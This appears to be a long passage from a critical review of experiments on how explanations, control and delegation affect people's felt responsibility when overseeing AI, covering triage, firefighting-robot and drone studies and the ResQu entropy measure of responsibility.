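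The two studies also differ on control. The seven professionals felt no control when the AI decided alone, and their main complaint was that they could not overrule it. The 21 later participants reported about as much control in that condition as in the others. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to their questions, because a person can agree that the beds were well distributed without having felt in control. A better test varies only what people can do, as in *Don't blame me* (2026), where participants with only one permitted action felt less responsible than those with several.

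Van den Bosch and colleagues asked their participants similar questions about age, gender, profession and family, and found no relationship between the answers and how the participants then treated patients. A participant who said that married people with children should have priority was no more likely to give them a better bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that direct questions don't make people reflect deeply enough, and that presenting situations that engage their emotions would work better. Their method of comparison may also explain the result, since the match was just as poor when the AI was applying the participants' stated values.

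If ticking a box doesn't express a considered conviction, the professionals in the first study had less reason to see their own convictions in the AI's decisions. The nurse may have ticked "patients below 60" in a few seconds, without imagining the 71-year-old man who would lose a bed because of it. She would understand the rule when the AI applied it, but could still feel that she had never decided anything about him.

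### Showing people what their instructions will do

Van der Waa and colleagues noticed that the professionals felt in control when they could immediately see the effect of their actions. Moving a patient from the AI's list to their own had a visible result, but their answers to a questionnaire took effect later, across many patients, and in combination with other rules. For such cases, they propose that the AI explain the consequences of a person's instructions before the person gives them, for instance by simulating how it would behave.

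If the proposal were applied to the scoring rule, the professional might tick the three boxes and then see a simulated shift in which the doctor with average symptoms goes to intensive care and the teacher with severe symptoms goes to the ward. They could change their answers, ask for a smaller bonus, or keep the rule as it is. If they kept it, they would have accepted that result for those kinds of patients, and it would be harder to say later that they had played no role. Van der Waa and colleagues did not test this. They expect it to improve people's sense of control and their ability to judge whether an instruction will do what they want, but another experiment would be needed to find out whether people also feel more responsible.

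Timing matters too, since an explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that an AI could estimate how busy its overseer is, perhaps from physiological measurements, and adjust when and how it explains itself. They also suggest that the AI could motivate people under pressure to stay involved, since those people can be held responsible for its decisions. The second suggestion is less promising, because the professionals had heard about their responsibility at the start and still distanced themselves from what the AI did.

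The professionals seem to have wanted facts about the patients. In the second round, five of them missed having the survival chances that the advising AI had shown in the first. They had taken these figures as an explanation of the AI's reasoning, although the AI had not presented them that way. A consequence explanation would mainly give a patient's chances with and without an intensive-care bed. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman later tested consequence explanations in a simulated fire (*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 2025). People who received them took more decisions away from the AI.

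## Explaining what is morally at stake

An overseer who reads about the possible consequences of a decision and then takes it over from an AI may feel responsible for what happens, or she may just have learned something useful about the options. Verhagen and colleagues favor the first interpretation, concluding from their firefighting experiment that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when an AI explains potential consequences. Unlike the triage study, their experiment compared an explanation of what was morally at stake with a technical explanation and with no added explanation, and participants could always overrule the AI.

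### The burning office building

The 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Sixty-eight were between 18 and 34, and nearly all had a university degree. Each supervised a simulated robot that searched 14 offices for victims and put out fires, a task based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its own robot. The screen showed the time left before the building would collapse, the temperature, the number of victims, how fast the smoke was spreading, the location of the fire's source, and whether a victim was close to it. The countdown to collapse started at 150 minutes, but each simulated minute lasted six seconds, so a mission took at most 15 minutes.

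Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to extinguish the fire or evacuate first, when the robot found mildly injured people in a burning office
- whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire
- whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim

The last two put rescuers at risk for the sake of others. The simulation softened this conflict somewhat, because firefighters who entered conditions that were too dangerous always turned back.

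Each participant completed one mission with each of two robots, and they saw the same type of explanation in both missions. Both robots followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible and differed only in how many decisions they left to the human. The researchers varied the order of the robots and of the two buildings, and found no sign that either order affected the results.

### When the robot hands over a decision

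The robots allocated decisions according to their predicted moral sensitivity, a number from 0 to 6 for how morally sensitive people would consider the situation. To make these predictions possible, the researchers first asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered most. They then described different versions of the four decisions to 54 people, who rated each version and explained what would have changed their rating. This produced 1,153 data points. For each kind of decision, the researchers fitted a linear regression, a formula that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the average rating. The formula for rescuing a critically injured victim is:

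M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if the victim is far from it.

The same 54 people also rated how comfortable they would be if a robot made the decision. On average, they became uncomfortable when the sensitivity rose above 4.2. The researchers chose one threshold on each side of this point. The less autonomous robot handed over every decision above 3.5, and the more autonomous robot handed over only those above 5.0.

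Suppose the building will hold for another 30 minutes, the temperature is above the safety threshold, and the victim is far from the source of the fire. Then T and D are both 0:

M = 6.47 − (0.050 × 30) = 4.97

The less autonomous robot asks the participant what to do. The more autonomous robot makes the decision itself unless the participant takes over. Small changes to the case lead to different results:

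| Minutes left | Temperature | Victim | M | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above threshold | Far from source | 4.97 | Hands over | Decides |
| 29 | Above threshold | Far from source | 5.02 | Hands over | Hands over |
| 30 | Above threshold | Close to source | 4.49 | Hands over | Decides |
| 30 | Below threshold | Far from source | 3.06 | Decides | Decides |

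In the first case, a difference of one minute on the building's clock, or six seconds of real time, is enough to change who decides, although it changes hardly anything morally. Any fixed threshold has this effect. Over whole missions, the less autonomous robot left 71% of decisions to the participant, compared with 19% for the more autonomous one.

The formulas predict how sensitive people find a decision, not how much is at stake in it. In the formula for choosing between searching and fighting the fire, one known victim adds 4.63 points and several add 4.65, so having more than one makes almost no difference. A decision can also be sensitive when the guidelines more or less settle it. If three mildly injured people are in a burning office, smoke is spreading fast and nobody has found the source, the guidelines point towards evacuating first, yet the predicted sensitivity is 2.20 + (0.31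 × 3) + 1.73 = 4.86.

### Three versions of the message

Whenever a decision came up, the robot sent a message describing the situation, the two options, who would decide, and how morally sensitive the decision was predicted to be. A third of the participants, the baseline group, got only this message. The experiment therefore tested what other information adds to a warning about moral sensitivity.

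The feature group also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score. The researchers calculated the contributions with SHAP, a common method that starts from the average prediction and divides a case's difference from that average among the features. As a simplified example, if the average rescue case had 45 minutes left and the features were independent, a case with 30 minutes left would get 0.050 × 15 = 0.75 extra points because of the shorter time. The chart could help participants understand why the robot had kept the decision or handed it over, but it gave no direct guidance on whether to send the firefighters in.

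The consequence group saw a similar-looking picture with the possible good and bad results of both options. For a rescue, it might show that firefighters could save the victim but get hurt, and that if they were held back, they would be safe but the victim could die.

The feature and consequence messages therefore differed in more than their moral content. The feature messages explained how a decision was allocated, while the consequence messages were about the decision itself, so people may have taken over more often simply because they had information they could use to choose. A group that read only about practical consequences, such as lost time or a blocked exit, would have helped separate the effect of moral information from that of useful information.

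The researchers also wrote the descriptions of the consequences by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the simulation, so the descriptions did not come from the reasoning of the robot, which followed fixed rules. Even if reading them made participants feel responsible, it told them only what might happen in the building, not why the robot would choose one option over the other.

### More takeovers, especially in sensitive cases

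In Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, participants who read about consequences overruled the robot's allocations significantly more than either the feature group or the baseline group. They measured agreement as the share of the robot's allocations that a participant left unchanged, and ranked these shares from lowest to highest because they were not normally distributed. The 72 participants each completed two missions, giving 144 scores, so groups that behaved alike would each have an average rank of about 72.5. The consequence group averaged 59.0, the feature group 78.1 and the baseline group 80.3.

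A second analysis counted, for each decision, whether the participant left the allocation alone, took the decision over, or passed it to the robot. The consequence group took over more decisions than expected if explanations had no effect, and the baseline group took over fewer. The association was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one).

The second analysis's p-value, below 0.0001, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The published figures imply roughly 1,900 decisions, or about 26 per person. The test treats them all as independent, but someone who likes to intervene will do so repeatedly. The analysis of ranks avoids most of this problem because it uses one score per person and mission. It also showed an effect of explanations, but with a p-value only somewhere below 0.05.

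The effect may be larger than the average suggests in the cases that matter most. With the more autonomous robot, participants in the consequence group took over more often once the sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the rates in the other two groups stayed flat. In this range, the robot was keeping decisions that the 54 survey respondents would, on average, have been uncomfortable leaving to it. If the longer message had merely made people more inclined to interfere, takeovers would probably have increased similarly for trivial decisions. But this pattern comes from a chart and was not itself tested statistically. Each point represents 25 observations on average, and some represent only 12.

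Takeovers were still uncommon. By the researchers' standard, participants working with the more autonomous robot should have taken over decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. Across all three groups, they took over an average of 27% of these decisions, though people varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to act on the responsibility they had assumed.

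The participants may instead have seen no need to act. The robot followed the guidelines, and in most missions every victim got out. In interviews, people who had not intervened mostly said they trusted the robot and found it competent, predictable and ethical. The standard comes from the average comfort of other people, and the researchers acknowledge that it is subjective. So a participant who is content to let a reliable robot make a decision rated 4.6 has not obviously neglected a duty.

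### No clear effect on trust or overall control

The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the robots' competence or in moral qualities such as sincerity and integrity. This is some evidence against the idea that people took over because the list of consequences made them suspicious of the robot, although the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The explanations also had no significant effect on how much participants said they agreed with the allocations and felt comfortable with them, even though the consequence group overruled the robot more. Perhaps some people in that group thought that a human should make certain decisions even if the robot would make them well. Two survey questions at the end of a mission may also be too crude to detect objections to a few decisions.

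The researchers had predicted that consequence explanations would increase meaningful human control. They measured it with a composite score, following a method from a focus group with experts that Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, had used to work out how to evaluate such teams. The score has five components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

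- how much control participants felt they had
- how well they knew the situation, according to multiple-choice questions during the mission
- how well they understood the robot, also according to multiple-choice questions
- how appropriate their interventions were, given the 4.2 standard
- how they rated moral responsibility

The final score is the lowest of the five, on the reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. A participant with scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.60 gets 0.45. Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), gives the example of an overloaded operator who understands the robot and her responsibility perfectly but scores zero overall because she cannot intervene in time.

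The explanations made no significant difference to this composite (p = 0.17), but we can learn little about responsibility from that result. If an explanation had raised the participant's responsibility score from 0.60 to 1.00, her total would have stayed at 0.45, because the lowest component sets the total. Responsibility was the lowest component in only 12% of cases. Understanding the robot was most often the lowest, at 39%.

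Verhagen recommends looking at the components separately, and these do suggest a difference. Inappropriate interventions were the weakest component in 4% of cases in the consequence group, compared with 10% in the feature group and 16% in the baseline group. The feeling of control was the weakest in 24% of cases in the consequence group, compared with about 17% in the feature group and 16% in the baseline group. Seeing the consequences may have helped people choose when to step in but also put them under more strain, since every takeover gave them another decision to make under time pressure. The researchers did not report significance tests for these percentages. They also found no significant effect of the explanations on how many victims participants rescued, but participants rescued everyone in most missions, which left little room for improvement.

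The robots' autonomy had clearer effects. Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7), agreed more with its allocations, and had a higher composite control score with it (51% against 47%). The scoring partly favored this robot. Because the less autonomous robot never kept a decision above 3.5, a participant who never intervened would get full marks for appropriate interventions with it, but would be scored as missing a series of interventions with the more autonomous robot.

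Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous robot. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over almost four times the share of decisions that the other did. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. The trust and agreement ratings support the conclusion better than the stated preferences.

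### Whether participants felt responsible

In one sense, anyone who takes over a decision takes on responsibility for it, because making it is now their job. If Verhagen and colleagues mean only this, their claim follows directly from the takeovers. But they also connect the result with moral awareness and with people's sense of their duties. The takeovers alone are weak evidence for these claims about what participants thought and felt.

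The experiment did ask about responsibility. After each mission, participants rated how far they held themselves morally responsible for bad outcomes, such as the loss of victims or risk to firefighters, and how far they held the robot responsible. Both answers were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged them. Three people with opposite views could therefore get the same score:

| Own responsibility | Robot's responsibility | Average |
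|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average measures how much responsibility a person assigns in total, not how much they accept themselves. The researchers do not mention reversing the robot's rating before averaging. Doing so would separate these three people, but it would also give someone who held both parties fully responsible the same score as someone who held neither responsible. The self-rating would have been informative on its own, but the researchers did not report it separately for the three groups.

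Participants also rated a version of the triage study's statement about feeling responsible for people's well-being. The researchers combined it with six other statements, including some about time pressure and keeping an overview, to measure experienced control. Again, they reported no separate result for it.

The interviews offer more direct but limited evidence. The researchers spoke to 22 of the 72 participants and sorted their reasons for taking over. Human control and responsibility came up as a reason five times in the consequence group, four times in the feature group and never in the baseline group. This might mean that any additional explanation makes people think about responsibility. But if thinking about responsibility caused the consequence group's extra takeovers, the feature group, which mentioned it almost as often, should have made more of them too. Instead, its agreement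 rank was close to that of the baseline group. The numbers are too small to show whether thinking about responsibility had this effect.

One participant in the consequence group explained a takeover by saying that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". A person can hold this view about what machines should be allowed to do without feeling personally responsible for the victims. The remark also refers to moral sensitivity, which the robot reported to all three groups, so it doesn't show that the consequences prompted the takeover.

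The researchers are more cautious about possible causes. They write that the consequences "perhaps" reminded participants of their forward-looking responsibility and "probably" did more to meet the epistemic condition. The second suggestion is plausible, because someone who has just read that a rescue could injure the firefighters cannot easily claim that she didn't know. But she can meet that condition without feeling responsible.

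The researchers' claim that explanations can raise moral awareness has a similar gap. The multiple-choice questions tested whether participants knew how many people needed rescuing, where the fire had started, and which features determined whether it was safe to enter. None asked which values were in conflict or who would bear the risk. Participants in the consequence group may well have been more aware of the conflict and the risk, since their message was about them, but the researchers inferred this from behavior.

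Data already collected could provide some of the missing evidence. Every participant rated their own responsibility after each mission, so comparing these ratings across the three groups would be a simple first test. Verhagen and colleagues report that they stored the anonymous data in a research repository. They also published the simulation software and registered their hypotheses in advance. A new experiment could ask about responsibility immediately after individual decisions, including those that participants left to the robot. Quite possibly, consequence explanations make people take over more decisions but feel no more responsible for the ones they leave to the robot.

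Verhagen had planned to ask about responsibility in interviews after the simulation, where participants could have explained their answers, but the experiment used the two ratings instead. His dissertation repeats the conclusion about moral responsibility slightly more weakly, as something the findings "suggest". Related projects at the same university concentrated on technical explanations. Wu (2024) studied adding contrastive explanations to feature explanations in a firefighting simulation, and Pietroianu (2024) studied written feature explanations. Verhagen's dissertation also tests a system that explains where a firefighting robot will drive next, which is more a navigation problem than an ethical one.

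### Moral context without a moral argument

Neither robot argued for a moral view. In the rescue case, the consequence explanation could describe the danger to the firefighters and to the victim, but participants had to decide for themselves which mattered more. The experiment therefore tested the effect of moral context, but not the effect of a reason explanation, such as the claim that the firefighters should stay out because a small chance of saving one person does not justify risking several others.

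Such a claim might have had a different effect. Participants who disagreed would have had something specific to reject, as Herbert did when he learned why the hiring system had marked April down. Others might have found the argument convincing and seen no reason to take over. Takeovers increased after participants saw a list of consequences for both options, but that doesn't show which reaction would be more common. Finding out would require experiments with AI moral arguments.

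The list also covered only one kind of moral consideration, consequences. Verhagen and colleagues expected consequences to support moral awareness because they fit closely with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results. Many people also care about things other than results, such as whether the firefighters volunteered or whether someone promised the victim that help was coming. On the nurse's ward, a list of survival chances would likewise leave out that the man had arrived first.

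## How control over a decision affects felt responsibility

If the nurse had no way to take over, a perfect explanation would show her exactly why the AI chose to give the woman the bed, but she could not stop it. She would meet the epistemic condition for responsibility but not the control condition. She would not deserve blame, but she might still feel responsible.

In the triage study, the professionals felt least responsible when the AI decided alone, but the explanations and the order of the rounds could have contributed to that. An experiment with a simulated drone isolates the effect of control better, because the participants did the same task and differed only in how many actions they could choose from.

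### One permitted action

In *Don't blame me*, 274 people recruited online each watched ten 40-second flights of a delivery drone. In every flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm signaled that the participant should step in. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some could choose freely among the six. For the others, a simulated AI grayed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action stayed available in every flight except the last, which was set up to end in a crash whatever the participant did, so that everyone would experience at least one.

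Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with one permitted action agreed significantly less than those with two, four or six. The researchers compared the groups' ranked answers with a Kruskal-Wallis test but did not publish standardized effect sizes. Dividing the test's statistic, H, by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the number of permitted actions accounts for. For felt responsibility this is 98.87 / 273, or 36%, a large effect for a psychology experiment.

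| What participants rated | H | Share of variation in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash, or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

Ratings of the system's responsibility differed significantly only between people with one action and people with six, though the abstract describes these ratings as unchanged. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

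The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference, but felt responsibility did not grow in proportion to the number of actions. Almost all of the change came between one action and two. The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

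That conclusion needs a qualification. Nobody had a meaningful choice in the last flight, since participants with six actions had no more power to save the drone than those with one. If participants were thinking of the last crash when they answered, their sense of responsibility depended on whether they seemed to have a choice. The researchers warn that designers could exploit this by offering overseers "pseudo-choices" that make no difference.

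Participants may also have been thinking of earlier crashes. In the first nine flights, people with several options made more mistakes than people with one, so they really had caused more crashes. Comparing only participants who had made no earlier mistakes would help separate the two explanations.

People with one action could also reject it, and did so in 22 of 700 decisions. Many overseers in real institutions have a similar job, approving or refusing whatever the system proposes. The result suggests that being able to refuse adds little to felt responsibility when refusing doesn't solve the problem. The nurse has a better alternative than these participants did, because she can take the decision away from the AI and give the bed to someone else.

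Every group saw the same kind of video and the same instrument readings, but people who had only one action available were less likely to say that they could have foreseen the crash or understood why it happened. They also decided faster, so perhaps they paid less attention to information they could not use. Control seems to affect how much people feel they know, and an explanation may be less effective for someone who cannot act on it.

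The AI never explained why it had grayed out an action, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have made up for the lost choice. An experiment could test this by giving half of each group an explanation of what each option puts at risk. The experiment would also need higher stakes, since losing a parcel drone in a simulation is a minor harm.

### Delegating a decision and sharing it

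Unlike the drone's overseers, participants in Hüholt (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, could choose to give up control. They could pick between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice without learning the outcome. Participants were randomly assigned either an AI or another participant as the available delegate. In the larger of two experiments, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a person.

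Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how responsible they liked to be, how responsible they felt, and how much moral obligation they felt. (For some of them the donation was hypothetical, and they rated what they would feel.) The averages were:

| Available delegate | Decided themselves | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 3.97 | 3.21 | 0.76 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | 1.00 |

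Hüholt interprets this as evidence that people delegate to shift responsibility and that an AI makes it easier. She leaves open whether delegating makes people feel less responsible or whether people who feel less responsible are more likely to delegate. The data can't show which, because participants chose whether to delegate.

The averages give some reason to doubt that the AI had an additional effect. People who delegated to an AI rated their responsibility only 0.08 points lower than people who delegated to a person. Most of the extra difference comes from those who kept the decision, who gave higher ratings when the alternative was an AI. This is what one would expect if the option of an AI delegate drew away some people who did not feel strongly about deciding and left a more committed group behind. A fairer comparison includes everyone, because chance determined which delegate they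 could use:

AI available: (0.278 × 3.13) + (0.722 × 4.13) = 3.85

Person available: (0.183 × 3.21) + (0.817 × 3.97) = 3.83

Offering people an AI delegate instead of a human one made practically no difference to the average rating. Delegating may still lower felt responsibility, but these figures are poor evidence that it matters whether the delegate is an AI or a human.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Across four studies, 1,801 participants imagined a two-member team that processes loans at a bank. One member was an employee, and the other was either a second employee or an AI. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the scenario did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants rated the first employee's responsibility from 0 to 100. In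 some versions, they imagined being that employee.

In every study, people rated the employee as more responsible with an AI teammate than with a human one, by 7 to 14 points. The effect was smallest in the first study, where people rated themselves at 47.8 with an AI and 40.8 with a human colleague, a small difference of 0.24 standard deviations. When people rated themselves in the later studies, the difference was about 10 points, or roughly half a standard deviation.

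Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own than a person, so they assigned more of the blame to the teammate who could have questioned or overruled it. Neither how much of a mind participants thought the AI had nor a threat to their self-worth explained the effect. On this account, relative control matters. People in the scenario have no more power over the loan when their colleague is an AI, but they seem to have more compared with that colleague.

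Working with an AI made participants harder on themselves, but this only partly offset the well-known tendency to excuse oneself. Although the researchers also claim that the effect is strong enough to counteract that tendency, participants with an AI teammate in the fourth study still rated their own responsibility at 55.6, below the 64.1 they gave another employee in the same position.

The Karlsruhe experiment and the bank studies mostly measured different things. Hüholt compared people who delegated a decision with people who kept it. In the bank studies nobody delegated the decision, and participants divided responsibility for a known harm between two members of a team. A loan officer could feel less responsible after handing a file to the AI than after assessing it herself, and still accept more of the blame for a mistake made jointly with an AI than for one made with a human colleague.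 The two findings would conflict if delegating to an AI lowered felt responsibility more than delegating to a person, but the averages cast doubt on that part of Hüholt's result.

Harm probably matters too. Both of Hüholt's charities help children, and participants who delegated never found out which one got the money, so they had little to feel guilty about. The bank's mistake hurt people, and someone had to take responsibility for it. But participants in the bank studies said what they would think in an imagined case, where accepting responsibility has no consequences. The researchers also did not preregister these studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

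Neither set of experiments included explanations, but both suggest ways a moral explanation could backfire. In Hüholt's smaller experiment, 44% of those who delegated to an AI said it would make a better decision, against 4% of those who delegated to a person. In the larger one, participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI as more capable when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). Participants who could only delegate to a person showed no such difference. Hüholt suspects that some people talk themselves into trusting the AI so they can hand over an uncomfortable choice, and that information about how it decides might make this easier. A well-argued moral explanation could have the same effect. It might also make the AI seem more autonomous, and if Nyilasy and colleagues are right about autonomy, people would then assign more responsibility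 to the AI and less to themselves.

### Giving an instruction to a computer

Someone who tells an AI in advance what to prioritize, as the triage professionals did, has some control over its decisions. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studies a very simple version of this control. It distinguishes the feeling of agency, an immediate and mostly unconscious sense of "I did that", from the judgment of agency, a person's later, considered view of whether they caused something.

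The judgment is easy to measure by asking people. To measure the feeling, the researchers used an effect called intentional binding. When people deliberately do something that has a clear result, they tend to perceive the action and the result as closer together in time than they were. Participants estimated short intervals, and the researchers treated underestimates as a sign of agency.

In the second and more informative of two online experiments, 50 people played a game. When they pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved in that direction and won or lost ten points. In one condition participants chose the direction with the arrow keys, and in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. They estimated either the time between the key press and the voice or the time between the voice and the movement. After each block of 18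 trials, they rated how much they had caused the character's movement.

Participants underestimated the first interval by about 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for its length, but did not underestimate the second. Being able to choose the direction made no significant difference to either estimate, but it had a large effect on the ratings. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen it. In the first experiment, where 36 people moved a square around the screen with no goal, the signs of agency also weakened from the first event to the last.

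Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over the final result of instructing a computer, although they may judge that they caused it. The evidence that this feeling is absent is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The second interval started with the computer's voice, so participants were estimating the time between two events that they only heard and saw. The adjustment for length also makes the errors average roughly zero across the experiment, so if the error for one interval is below zero, the error for the other will tend to be above it. The estimates show that the two intervals differ, but not that participants felt no agency over the movement.

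The ratings are more useful for understanding the nurse. In the game, an arrow key decided one movement, and the player saw the result in about a second. The nurse's instruction to favor "patients below 60" also affected the outcome, but the connection was much harder to see. An explanation could show the connection by telling the nurse that her choice of priority is why the woman gets the bed. It would reveal control that the nurse already had and could use differently on her next shift, though it would give her no new control.

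Didion and colleagues recommend some "friction" when people should take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. The system would deliberately slow them down so that they reflect. On the ward, this might work when the nurse fills in her questionnaire, but it would be dangerous during her thirty seconds. Judging that you made a cartoon ghost move is very different from feeling accountable for a death, and the researchers caution that their simple task may not predict behavior when more is at stake.

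### How much of a decision is the human's

So far, control has meant what people could do or thought they could do. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) instead propose a way to calculate how much a person actually contributes to the outcomes of a system shared with automation. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties an institution assigns to the person.

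The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. The human's share of responsibility is:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy here, not the test statistic in the drone study. Z is the outcome, and Y is everything the automation contributes, including the data it collects, its analysis and the action it selects. If the system only makes a recommendation, Y is that recommendation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know what the automation did. In the model, the remaining uncertainty can come only from the human, so the ratio H(Z | Y)/H(Z) represents the human's unique contribution. It is 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation,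 and 0 if the automation completely determines it.

When the person has the final say, the outcome is the person's choice, X, and the share equals [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the choice and the recommendation, Y. A later paper by the same researchers has H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator, evidently by mistake.

Suppose the AI recommends for or against an intensive-care bed, the nurse decides, and half of all patients get one. The entropy of the outcome is then 1 bit. Suppose also that the recommendation predicts her decision 90% of the time, whether it is for or against. Then her share is:

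−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

The share falls steeply as her decisions become more predictable:

| How often the recommendation predicts her decision | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A persuasive explanation can therefore reduce a person's share. If the nurse follows 90% of unexplained recommendations but 99% of those that come with a convincing moral argument, the explanations lower her share from 0.47 to 0.08. She understands the decisions better and has the same power to refuse, but her choices add less to what the AI already supplied. An explanation that exposed bad reasons would raise her share, because she would overrule the AI more often.

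The share measures how much a person's decisions vary independently of the AI, regardless of how well she makes them, so a low share doesn't prove that she has neglected her job. One nurse might examine every patient carefully and reach the AI's conclusion 99% of the time, while another accepts 99% of its recommendations unread and rejects the rest on a whim. Both have a share of 0.08. A third who ignores the AI and tosses a coin has a share of 1, though nobody would call that responsible. A fourth who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends has a share of 0.

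The measure is also an average over many cases, so it does not assign responsibility for a particular death. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an existing formula for single events, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. The nurse on the ward could have sent the man to intensive care by taking over. Nothing else had to change, so N is 0 and her responsibility for that assignment is 1. Her average share over a whole year could still be only 0.08. Both figures can be correct, so the hospital and the nurse could each cite a different one.

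### Small shares and final decisions

Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon that detects possible targets and leaves the final decision to a human. They assume the human is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. If the system is more than twice as good as the human at distinguishing targets from other objects, the human's share of responsibility drops below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. Leaving time pressure aside, the share is the same whether the human must approve every attack or can only stop one. They therefore consider it misleading to promise meaningful control simply by keeping a human in the loop.

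The human's share stays higher when the human and the system's designers disagree about values. Suppose the system is three times as good as the human at recognizing targets, but the human considers hitting a civilian a far worse mistake than the designers assumed. A rational human will then rely on the system less, and if the disagreement is large enough, the human's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. This matters especially for moral decisions, where people often agree about the facts but disagree about their importance. Unlike a confidence score, an explanation of how an AI ranks the conflicting values could show an overseer that she has a reason to deviate from the AI's recommendation.

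*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified what they saw with the help of systems of varying quality. The researchers compared the share of responsibility the model predicted for a perfectly rational person with the share they calculated from participants' actual choices and with participants' own assessment of how much they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both, so people seem to notice, at least roughly, when they are contributing little.

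The one systematic exception was that participants who were bad at the task relied too little on systems much better than they were, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. In the journal version, Douer and Meyer (2021) add that people's behavior also depended on how capable they believed themselves and the system to be. An overseer can therefore have a larger share of the responsibility because she misjudges her own ability, and her patients may be worse off as a result.

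The participants assessed their contribution to a task without moral stakes, and contribution is only one part of felt responsibility. The nurse could believe that the AI made most of the decision and still feel responsible for the man's death. A strong correlation also does not mean that the participants' estimates were accurate, since people could consistently overestimate their contribution and still rank the systems correctly.

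If the correlation also held for moral explanations, a persuasive one would lower people's sense of contribution along with their measured share. But it could also strengthen that sense, because someone who has considered the AI's argument and agrees with it may feel that the decision is her own, even though she is now more predictable. An experiment would have to record both people's choices and their feelings to find out which happens.

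### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that we should worry about control gaps and that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some of the harm that autonomous machines cause is nobody's fault, and blame for the rest belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. A control gap exists when a machine's control over what it does falls short of the standard needed to keep its risks morally acceptable. Making overseers feel more responsible for decisions they contribute little to would not close that gap. On the ward, the urgent task would be to correct a scoring rule that endangers patients, since the rule would be no safer if someone felt guilty about it.

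Their control gap is a defect of the machine, but Douer and Meyer describe a related mismatch, in which an institution can give someone the duty to supervise a system without much influence over its results. She may then become a scapegoat when it fails, and they warn that she may also blame herself for outcomes to which she contributed very little.

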